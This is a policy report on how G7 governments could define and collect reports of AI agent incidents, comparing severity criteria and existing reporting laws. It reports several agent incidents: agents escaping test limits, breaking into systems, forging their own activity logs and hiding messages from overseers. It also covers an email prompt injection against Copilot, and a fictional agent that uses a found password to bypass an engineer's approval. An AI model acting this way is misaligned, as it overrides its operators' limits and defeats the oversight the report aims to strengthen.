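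The G7 would also have to choose whether the mechanism covers whole sectors or only the essential functions within them. Covering only essential functions would exclude peripheral systems such as the Medicare portal, and therefore almost all of the year's known incidents in critical sectors. A sector-wide test would include more trivial events, which the severity test would then have to remove.

Gomez and colleagues reject any sector test. They argue that the need for governments to coordinate does not depend on an event's sector, and that equally severe events deserve the same response wherever they occur. This is a strong argument about how governments should respond to events they already know about, but a reporting rule must first establish who has to report. Without a sector limit, every business with an agent would have to study the rule. The drawback of the limit is that an early failure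 in an ordinary business goes unreported, even if the same agent also runs in hospitals.

### Severity

Gomez and colleagues designed a set of criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and then tried it on ten cases. Most of the team belongs to the AI governance taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a non-profit organisation. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance, and kept eight:

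1. Did AI help to cause the event, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, apply?
3. Did the event involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or loss of the developer's control? If so, it goes to the highest level at once, even without confirmed harm.
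4. Does it share a root cause with earlier events? If so, the assessors judge the events as a group.
5. Has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. If the event was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

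These questions lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group uses Anthropic's coding agent to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised deepfakes, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour | Escalate |
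| Researchers open an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtain about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Around 500,000 weekly users of ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stop an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
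| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to tell authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds influence campaigns that use AI | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events where AI's role was easy to identify, such as the espionage campaign. They excluded the ricin plot because nobody could confirm that AI had contributed, the military case because existing rules leave it out, and the school shooting because AI had not helped cause the attack, though it might have helped detect it. These results follow from the criteria as written, but the ricin case shows that a strict test of causation can exclude an event governments might want to discuss.

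Harm that accumulates was harder to assess. A single deepfake or a single conversation with a distressed user scores low, and nobody can establish for each conversation whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Both cases could still qualify under the fourth criterion, which groups the events. But the paper is inconsistent about how severe the grouped harm was. Gomez and colleagues report that the grouped events passed the test for severe harm, but also that neither case reached the severe level in any single category of harm once they applied measurable descriptions. Both scored in the middle of the scale in several categories, and the method has no way to add categories together, so the final decision to escalate seems to have rested on the assessors' judgement.

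The exercise led Gomez and colleagues to four weaknesses in existing rules, including the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI:

- Most of the triggers require confirmed harm. A developer may see thieves copy its model but never learn what they did with it.
- The rules assess each event separately, so a thousand small failures with one cause may never count.
- Some thresholds are impossible for a company to test in practice, such as whether an event infringed fundamental rights. Others are measurable but so high that they miss moderate harm.
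- The rules assume an event with a beginning and an end, and so miss harm that continues at a low level across a large population.

For continuing harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses rise above an agreed level. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate of harm. In critical sectors, this could mean a sudden rise in the share of appointments that hospital scheduling agents lose. Gomez and colleagues concede that too few AI incidents have been recorded to establish a normal rate.

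The test is limited evidence for a G7 rule. The same team wrote the criteria and judged the results, and other assessors might have judged them differently. All ten cases were notable enough to attract attention, so they don't show how many ordinary errors would trigger a false alarm. Three of the cases directly involved agents, and none resembled a market or grid disrupted by agents each working as designed. The immediate trigger for loss of control also needs a minimum threshold, because a broad reading would require international coordination over 20 incomplete visa forms.

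Two of the ideas are still worth adopting. A G7 threshold should let some events qualify before anyone confirms harm, and let related events count together. The second is difficult to apply across organisations. If an agent misfiles a few prescriptions in each of fifty hospitals, no hospital reaches the threshold, so none reports, and the government never receives the reports it would need to group. Often only the developer can see all fifty, which is a reason to make developers responsible for grouping failures among their customers.

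### The dispute over near misses

One argument for making near-miss reporting compulsory is that the developer may be the only witness. When an agent harms somebody, the victim may complain, but a near miss usually has no victim. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting of AI incidents in general because developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to disclose it. That argument is stronger for near misses. Gomez and colleagues find precedents for handling near misses in aviation, industrial safety and finance, but no binding AI rule that requires companies to report them.

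Hoefer adds that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals a single failure. He also cites GovAI's recommendation that reporting regimes expand to cover near misses and encourage early candour. The US agencies accept near-miss reports but do not require them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for reserving formal incident reports for events that meet precise thresholds and using voluntary channels for anomalies, most near misses and other early signs. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper distinguishes formal reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, in which companies and others continuously exchange findings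 and rely on trust.

The Forum's main reasons are that broad duties produce so many reports that officials may overlook the serious ones, and that vague duties lead companies to report different things, so nobody can compare the results. Compulsion can also reduce candour, because a company will tell its engineers to share less if a remark in a voluntary forum might trigger a legal duty to report. Hoefer, who favours better reporting, recognises a similar problem, since a frank account of what a company knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

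The volume of reports is a convincing argument against requiring developers to report every near miss. If one in a million of the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed contained an attempt that its controls blocked, this requirement would have produced thousands of reports from a single developer.

The argument about candour is weaker. The Forum is advising against a duty that its own members would bear, and it offers no evidence that a reporting law has reduced sharing between AI companies. It says the first year of its sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples. More important for the G7, the companies have so far piloted the agreement only among themselves, and the Forum is still exploring what it might share with governments. Even if such a voluntary channel works very well, it could leave the G7 governments without warning.

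Part of the dispute is about terminology. The visa case was a near miss under the OECD's definition because it did no clear harm, but an incident under the American one because the model crossed a limit. A sensible dividing line is whether the operator's controls held. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and the controls stop it, the event is a near miss, and a voluntary report is enough. If the agent gets out and the target's defences stop it, the operator has already lost control, and mandatory reporting is justified if the event also meets the tests of sector and severity. Developers would then not have to report every attempt that their own controls blocked, but they could not class a failed break-in at a hospital as a near miss just because the hospital was well defended.

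### A draft definition

A reportable agent incident could be an event, or a series of events with an apparent common cause, that meets all three of these conditions:

1. The actions of one or more AI agents, or the interaction between agents, cause harm or break an explicit or implicit limit that an operator had set. It makes no difference whether an attacker directed them.
2. An agent was working for an operator in a critical sector, or its actions reached a system or service in one.
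3. The event disrupted an essential service, endangered health or safety, disabled a safeguard on which an essential service relies, or involved an agent gaining or attempting non-public access to a system without its owner's permission.

A reasonable suspicion that all three conditions apply would be enough to require a report. Near misses and lesser events would go through a voluntary channel.

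The Medicare break-in and the failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare both meet all three conditions. The hijacked hospital agent qualifies because patient records left without permission, and the blackout qualifies because an essential service failed. The Italian water company whose agent switched off security updates would also have to report, even though nobody was harmed, because the agent had disabled a safeguard. If the definition were based on harm, the French and Canadian utilities with the same agent might not have heard about the problem until someone exploited it.

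The visa forms fall outside the compulsory rule because the site was open to the public, the model gained no special access and the department's work continued. As a single event, this seems too minor to report to seven governments, but an analyst looking for the pattern behind the summer's incidents would have wanted the May applications on file. The provision for a series of events does not help, because it applies only after someone has connected a second event with the first. Unless Anthropic reported the applications voluntarily, the governments would have missed one of the year's most useful early signals.

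Whether the Hugging Face attack would be reportable depends on which sectors governments list as critical. A platform for sharing AI models might count as communications or digital infrastructure, or as an ordinary software company, in which case the largest agent attack of the year would not be reportable. Governments could settle this case by naming the main AI developers and model platforms as critical in their own right, but that would extend the mechanism well beyond hospitals and power grids.

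Defence is harder to cover. Chan and colleagues name it as a high-risk sector, but governments commonly exclude military systems from AI rules and would be reluctant to tell even close allies that a military agent had failed. A rule that formally covered defence would probably produce few reports from the sector, which could give a false impression of safety.

Slow failures may never look like an event. If a benefits agency's agent wrongly rejects slightly more claims each month, the incident has no clear start date, and staff may attribute the rise to changes in the applicants. Failures caused by interactions between agents can also be hard to identify. The definition covers a blackout that several agents cause together, but the grid company must suspect the agents were involved before it can report the incident, and a first investigation would normally look for a broken cable or a human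 mistake.

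## What G7 members already require to be reported

The draft definition would have little effect on its own, because G7 governments can pass on only the reports they receive. Existing laws produce two kinds of report. AI laws cover the developers of the largest models, and most of these laws require a report only after serious harm. Cyber security and financial rules cover operators such as grid companies and banks. These rules set shorter deadlines, usually counted from discovery of the incident, and often have lower reporting thresholds, but they apply whether or not an AI agent was involved.

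| Member and duty | Who reports | Threshold | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU: AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Set by each country |
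| EU: NIS2 directive | Larger organisations in 18 sectors | Significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then one month | National cyber response team or authority | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important operators |
| EU: DORA regulation | Financial firms | Major IT incident | 4 hours after classification, and at most 24 after discovery | Financial supervisor | Set by each country |
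| US: California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State emergency office; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| US: New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
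| US: CIRCIA (needs a final rule) | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | CISA | No fixed fine; subpoena and court action |
| US: federal AI channels (voluntary) | AI developers | Control incidents and near misses; breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | "Immediately", with no legal deadline | NIST, NSA, CISA and the White House task force | None |
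| UK: NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services | Significant effect on the service's continuity | 72 hours | Sector regulator | £17 million |
| Canada: banking regulator's advisory | Federally regulated financial institutions | Technology or cyber incident that affects operations or could do so | 24 hours | Banking regulator | Closer supervision |
| Japan: 2025 cyber defence law | Designated infrastructure operators | Suspected unauthorised interference with important computers | Set by government order | Government ministries | Fine for defying an order to comply |

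Data protection laws, which the table leaves out, would also apply if a hospital's agent leaked patient records. They would have applied to few of the 2026 attacks, because most exposed no personal data.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

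The Act's definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's. It covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised because they have to build reporting procedures around them.

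A voluntary Code of Practice defines "undue delay" in days. Companies that sign it promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for serious cyber security breaches. These limits are counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved, so the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare break-in would not have counted. When the institute reviewed leading developers in 2025, it found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

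The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Staff and users who suspect a company of breaking the rules can now tell the Commission in confidence, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Their tips could reveal events that a developer preferred not to disclose.

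Article 73 should eventually matter more to critical sectors. It covers high-risk AI systems, including safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must notify a national authority of any serious incident. The Commission published draft guidelines in September 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), and Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected them to apply from August 2026.

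The reporting duty in Article 73 has little practical effect for now. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 73 is in a different part of the Act and kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. The amendment also postponed the rule that would require a hospital or utility to tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident.

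Until then, European operators report mainly under cyber security law. Under the NIS2 directive, an energy company or hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, meaning one that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. The incident need not be an attack, so an agent that wiped a hospital's patient database by mistake would probably qualify. The operator must state in the warning whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected, but it need not mention AI. NIS2 depends on national laws, and France and Germany both missed the October 2024 deadline for passing theirs.

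Financial firms report under a separate regulation, DORA, which has applied since January 2025. A bank whose payments agent caused a major IT failure would have to notify its supervisor within hours. As under NIS2, the report would describe what failed and would mention the agent only if the bank had already identified it as the cause.

The Italian water company whose agent switched off security updates would probably not have to report the incident under any of these rules, because its service kept running. It could report voluntarily under NIS2.

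### The United States

No federal law clearly requires companies to report agents that break out of their limits, as Fischer and Presta note, so the binding AI rules are state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

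- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

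Only the deception category applies before anyone is harmed. While working on the law, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and restricted some categories to actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

The law's limits on sharing also matter to the G7. The text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack allows state officials to send reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security, but does not mention foreign governments. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will see only an anonymised annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

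New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline will not speed up reporting of incidents that fall outside the definition.

For operators, the nearest US federal equivalent of NIS2 is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Its requirements apply only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Even with the rule in force, some agent failures would be hard to fit into it, because the US definition of a cyber incident requires action "without lawful authority". An agent that wiped a database it had permission to edit might not meet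 that definition.

The White House is building a separate channel for AI developers. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, demanded on 9 October that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications filed by Anthropic's model prompted this first action. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, in charge of designing the reporting process. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the process should give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force has 120 days to do its work, until about mid-February 2027.

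The channel relies on political pressure. The task force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their meeting. President Trump has called the related accord that AI executives signed in September "morally binding". According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), a White House framework drafted earlier that autumn had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models before their release. Nearly all the known agent incidents of the year involved models under test. The voluntary channel that NIST, NSA and CISA opened on 16 October does cover such models.

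The US government has also tried to make reporting less risky for companies. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes the White House AI task force's recommendation that federal agencies give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

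### The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since done the same, but Britain, Canada and Japan still rely mainly on cybersecurity and financial rules.

The UK's NIS Regulations require operators of essential services, in sectors such as energy, health and water, to report an incident within 72 hours if it significantly affects the continuity of their service. A government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed wider coverage and a first notice within 24 hours. For AI, the UK relies on its AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers and cannot compel them to report incidents.

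A Canadian federal bill would have required companies to notify the government of serious harm from high-impact AI systems, but it lapsed when Parliament ended its session in January 2025. Another bill, introduced that June, proposed to give designated operators in telecommunications, energy, finance and transport at most 72 hours to report cyber incidents. The federal banking regulator already asks banks to report, within 24 hours, any technology incident that affects or could affect their operations. This includes incidents that don't involve an attack, so it covers a malfunctioning AI agent better than the American definition does.

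Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes the technology, asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no penalties. The government may investigate harmful cases, but companies have no duty to report them. A cyber defence law passed the same month requires designated infrastructure operators to report suspected interference with important computers. This duty is due to start within eighteen months. Because that law focuses on intrusions, it would fit an agent that hacked a Japanese railway better than a dangerous mistake by the railway's own agent.

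### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

OpenAI told EU authorities about the attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The attack killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no obvious serious damage to property, so Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover it. Commission guidance does count cyber security breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. Herbosch reads the Act as requiring a report.

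Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers also disputed whether the Act covers incidents during testing, since it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission could also argue that the agents fell outside the exemption, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions, because they were acting on the live internet, although OpenAI had meant them to be isolated. If the exemption did apply, the EU's main reporting duty for AI developers would not cover most of the known incidents from 2026.

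The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Fischer and Presta described this as an investigation, but in early December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to begin in December or January. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, a basic fact it still lacked four months after the attack.

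OpenAI has filed at least one other report in Brussels, about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki in the spring and using it to send each other messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to avoid undue delay. The wiki case caused less obvious harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI still reported it. This suggests that companies may report events below the strict legal threshold when a regulator can investigate and fine them.

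California's SB 53 led to no report of the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was not meant to cover every cyber security incident involving an AI company.

Snow was clearly right about the categories that require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The deception category is more debatable. OpenAI's agents left secret messages for one another and forged some of their own activity records during tests that measured hacking skill and so were not designed to elicit deception. The outside investigators published their evidence of this on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow spoke. An official could still reasonably decide that small-scale forgery did not materially increase catastrophic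 risk. But SB 53 leaves the first decision to the developer, and in August the state had little besides OpenAI's own account to check that decision against.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

Another gap is that Article 55 and SB 53 require developers to report to a regulator, but not to tell the owner of a system that their agent has broken into it. If the Medicare break-in had met California's definition, OpenAI could have complied fully with SB 53 by reporting it to the state regulator alone.

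### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief examines the state and EU rules and recommends seven changes. The incidents of 2026 show how much each change would help.

1. Make reporting of near misses mandatory. This would close the widest gap in the state laws, provided that lawmakers defined a near miss as an event that could have caused the deaths, injuries or damage they list. The Hugging Face attack would then qualify.
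2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 already asks whether an incident involved internal use, so the change would matter most in the EU, where it would settle the argument about research.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI limited its outside investigators to 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. A legal mandate could remove such limits. It would not speed up the first warning.
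4. Require more reliable attribution of agents. The Philadelphia police could not tell that a machine had written the false tip they received. If victims could trace an agent to its source, governments would depend less on developers' willingness to come forward.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them. Preserved records are less useful if agents have altered them, so the rule would also need to protect logs from tampering.
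6. Test safe harbour arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some penalties. The American offer of regulatory flexibility is a step in this direction. So is the Commission's assurance that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither would stop a victim from suing.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons across the industry. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely. This recommendation comes closest to a warning system, although its audience is other developers, and a hospital using the same agent would need the warning as well.

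Near-miss reporting and coverage of testing would help the G7 most, because without them governments would not have received reports of the year's main incidents. GovAI's recommendations focus on frontier developers, so they would add little information from operators, and they would not lead anyone to detect incidents sooner.

### Open models and small developers

A hospital can download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy and run, and build an agent on its own computers. If the agent fails, the model's developer will probably never know. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that laws such as New York's leave this gap because they identify dangerous models by the money and computing power spent on training.

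Computing power is a poor measure of what an agent can do. A small model with access to a hospital's prescription system could cause more harm there than a large model that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would base the rules on an agent's autonomy, setting and tools. They also want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, which could include the model's developer, the firm that builds an agent on it and the organisation that runs the agent.

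Under California's law, a start-up that builds a scheduling agent on another company's frontier model is not a frontier developer and does not have to report incidents. The company that trained the model must report a critical safety incident involving the model, but only once it discovers the incident, and the start-up has no duty to tell the company about it.

Matias and Zhang's most worrying example is a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open-weight models could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next. The worm could adapt its strategy as it went. Because this was a research demonstration, it doesn't show how often such worms occur in practice. None of the best-documented agent incidents of 2026 involved a small firm using a downloaded model. Such incidents may be rare, or nobody may have been in a position to notice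 them.

Lowering the computing threshold alone would bring many small developers under laws written for a few large ones, and would still miss agents whose makers cannot see how customers use them. Requiring operators in critical sectors to report would be more effective, because a hospital knows it runs an agent even if it did not build the model. Hospitals would need help to comply. Matias and Zhang warn that no standards exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, and that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

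### What each member could send today

If the G7 opened its mechanism now, the EU would be the best source of reports on AI developers. The AI Office has OpenAI's notices about Hugging Face and the German wiki, and Anthropic has informed EU officials of a separate case. France, Germany and Italy could add reports of disruption at hospitals, energy companies and banks. Somebody would first have to identify which of those disruptions involved agents, because neither NIS2 nor DORA has a separate category for them.

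The United States has most of the developers but would have few compulsory reports to share. California may have none, since no publicly known incident has clearly met its threshold. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The annual summary due in January may give a first indication. The federal government could share what companies tell it voluntarily, such as Anthropic's report on the visa forms, and anything the White House task force receives once its process is in place.

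Britain could share operators' reports of serious disruption and the findings of its AI Security Institute, including the test in which a model submitted malicious code to an outside project. Canada's most useful contribution would probably come from its banking regulator, whose definition of an incident is broad enough to include an agent's mistakes. Japan could share anything companies choose to disclose about AI and, once its new reporting duty applies, reports of intrusions into designated infrastructure.

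## What a report would contain

If a Canadian bank, a German utility and a Californian AI developer found a fault in the same agent, any reports they filed would be on different forms. Governments could compare those reports only if everyone answered the same questions. The OECD published one set of questions in March 2025, in the common reporting framework by Perset and colleagues, which has 29 criteria for describing an AI incident or hazard.

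### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues drew 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal on product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news reports, and the independent AI Incidents Database. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps, making 29 in total, of which seven are mandatory.

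| Group | Criteria | Subjects | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, AI's link to the incident, submitter, supporting material, date, country, system name and version, developer or operator | The first five |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use | Severity and type |
| People and planet | 3 | Affected groups, effects on rights, relevant OECD principles | None |
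| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment | None |
| Data and input | 1 | Link to training data | None |
| AI model | 3 | Link to the model, usage rights, interaction of several AI systems | None |
| Task and output | 2 | Task, highest level of autonomy | None |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else | None |

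The framework is meant to help policymakers compare incidents across countries and identify high-risk systems. It supplements national reporting systems. Anyone can use it, which may explain why few items are mandatory, since a member of the public can describe what an AI system did but rarely knows which version was running.

The examples in the OECD's introduction to the framework, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, also differ greatly from the agent incidents of 2026. They include a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers who used deepfakes to pose as Brad Pitt, a hiring tool that discriminated against women, and a man who spent ten days in jail after a false facial recognition match. None of them involved an AI system carrying out a series of actions on other people's computers.

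A report that answers only the mandatory questions can omit the date, the country, the name of the AI system and any effect on critical infrastructure. A French official could then have two reports about the same agent without knowing it. Making these four items mandatory would be easy, because they are already on the optional list and Perset and colleagues expect some users to make more criteria mandatory.

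Other gaps require new questions. A reporter could describe an agent's permissions, its accounts and the order of its actions only in free text. The framework also records only one date, that of the first known occurrence. Hoefer distinguishes the times of an incident, its detection and its notification. All three were needed to calculate that detection took up most of the delay in the Medicare case.

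The question about autonomy is also too coarse. It offers four levels, from an AI system that only supports a person to one that acts with no person involved. An agent that should have waited for approval but acted without it fits two levels, one for how it was meant to work and one for what it did, and the difference between them is the most important fact about the incident.

### A fictional power cut

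Suppose Nordtal, a fictional regional grid operator in Germany, uses an agent to schedule power. Ferrand, a fictional French software firm, built the agent on an American company's model. The agent reads demand forecasts and proposes how to divide load between substations, and an engineer must approve each change.

On the evening of 3 March, the agent forecasts an overload at one substation and proposes moving 12 megawatts to another. At 17:31 the approval tool returns an error. The agent finds the password of a maintenance account in a configuration file, logs in to the switching system at 17:38 and moves the load two minutes later. The second substation has a transformer out of service, but the agent's copy of the network plan does not show this. A bus company's charging agent has also started charging buses there, because Nordtal's published schedule showed spare capacity at that substation.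 At 17:42 safety equipment disconnects an overloaded line, and 11,000 customers lose power for 38 minutes.

Nordtal's engineers first suspect a hardware fault. At 19:10 one of them traces the switching command to the agent's server, and Nordtal turns the agent off.

The event meets all three conditions of the draft definition, because an agent in a critical sector broke its operator's limits and disrupted an essential service. NIST, NSA and CISA give a similar example of a control incident, in which agents manipulate physical equipment in unauthorised ways.

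### Causes and evidence

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators look for a chain of causes. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three kinds:

- **System factors** are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it runs. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the software that connects the model to users and tools. Ferrand's scaffolding told the model to look for another method whenever a tool failed.
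- **Contextual factors** are the circumstances of a particular task. At Nordtal they were the broken approval tool, the readable password, the outdated network plan and the extra demand from the buses.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The agent bypassed the approval step when it should have stopped. Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws in an agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

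This division helps because each kind of cause has a different remedy, often carried out by a different organization. Ferrand can rewrite the scaffolding, Nordtal can move the password, and the model's developer can train the model to stop when it lacks approval. If the form listed the cause only as "agent error", none of them would know what to do.

Public information rarely allows such a precise diagnosis. In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could infer from public advisories that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults may need different fixes,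 so outsiders could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

An investigator needs three types of evidence to settle such questions. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding. System documentation shows how the developer built the agent and what has changed since. Tool information shows what each tool allowed the agent to do and the tool's state before and after the incident. Ezell and colleagues would put only basic facts and redacted logs in the report itself, and have companies keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

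### Questions about the agent

The exact version of both the model and the agent is the most useful addition for a warning system, because it lets officials connect reports from different countries. Both are needed because another utility might run the same American model in different scaffolding and face no danger, while a customer of Ferrand's would be at risk. The date of the last update also matters, because an update can introduce faults. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company suspected the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

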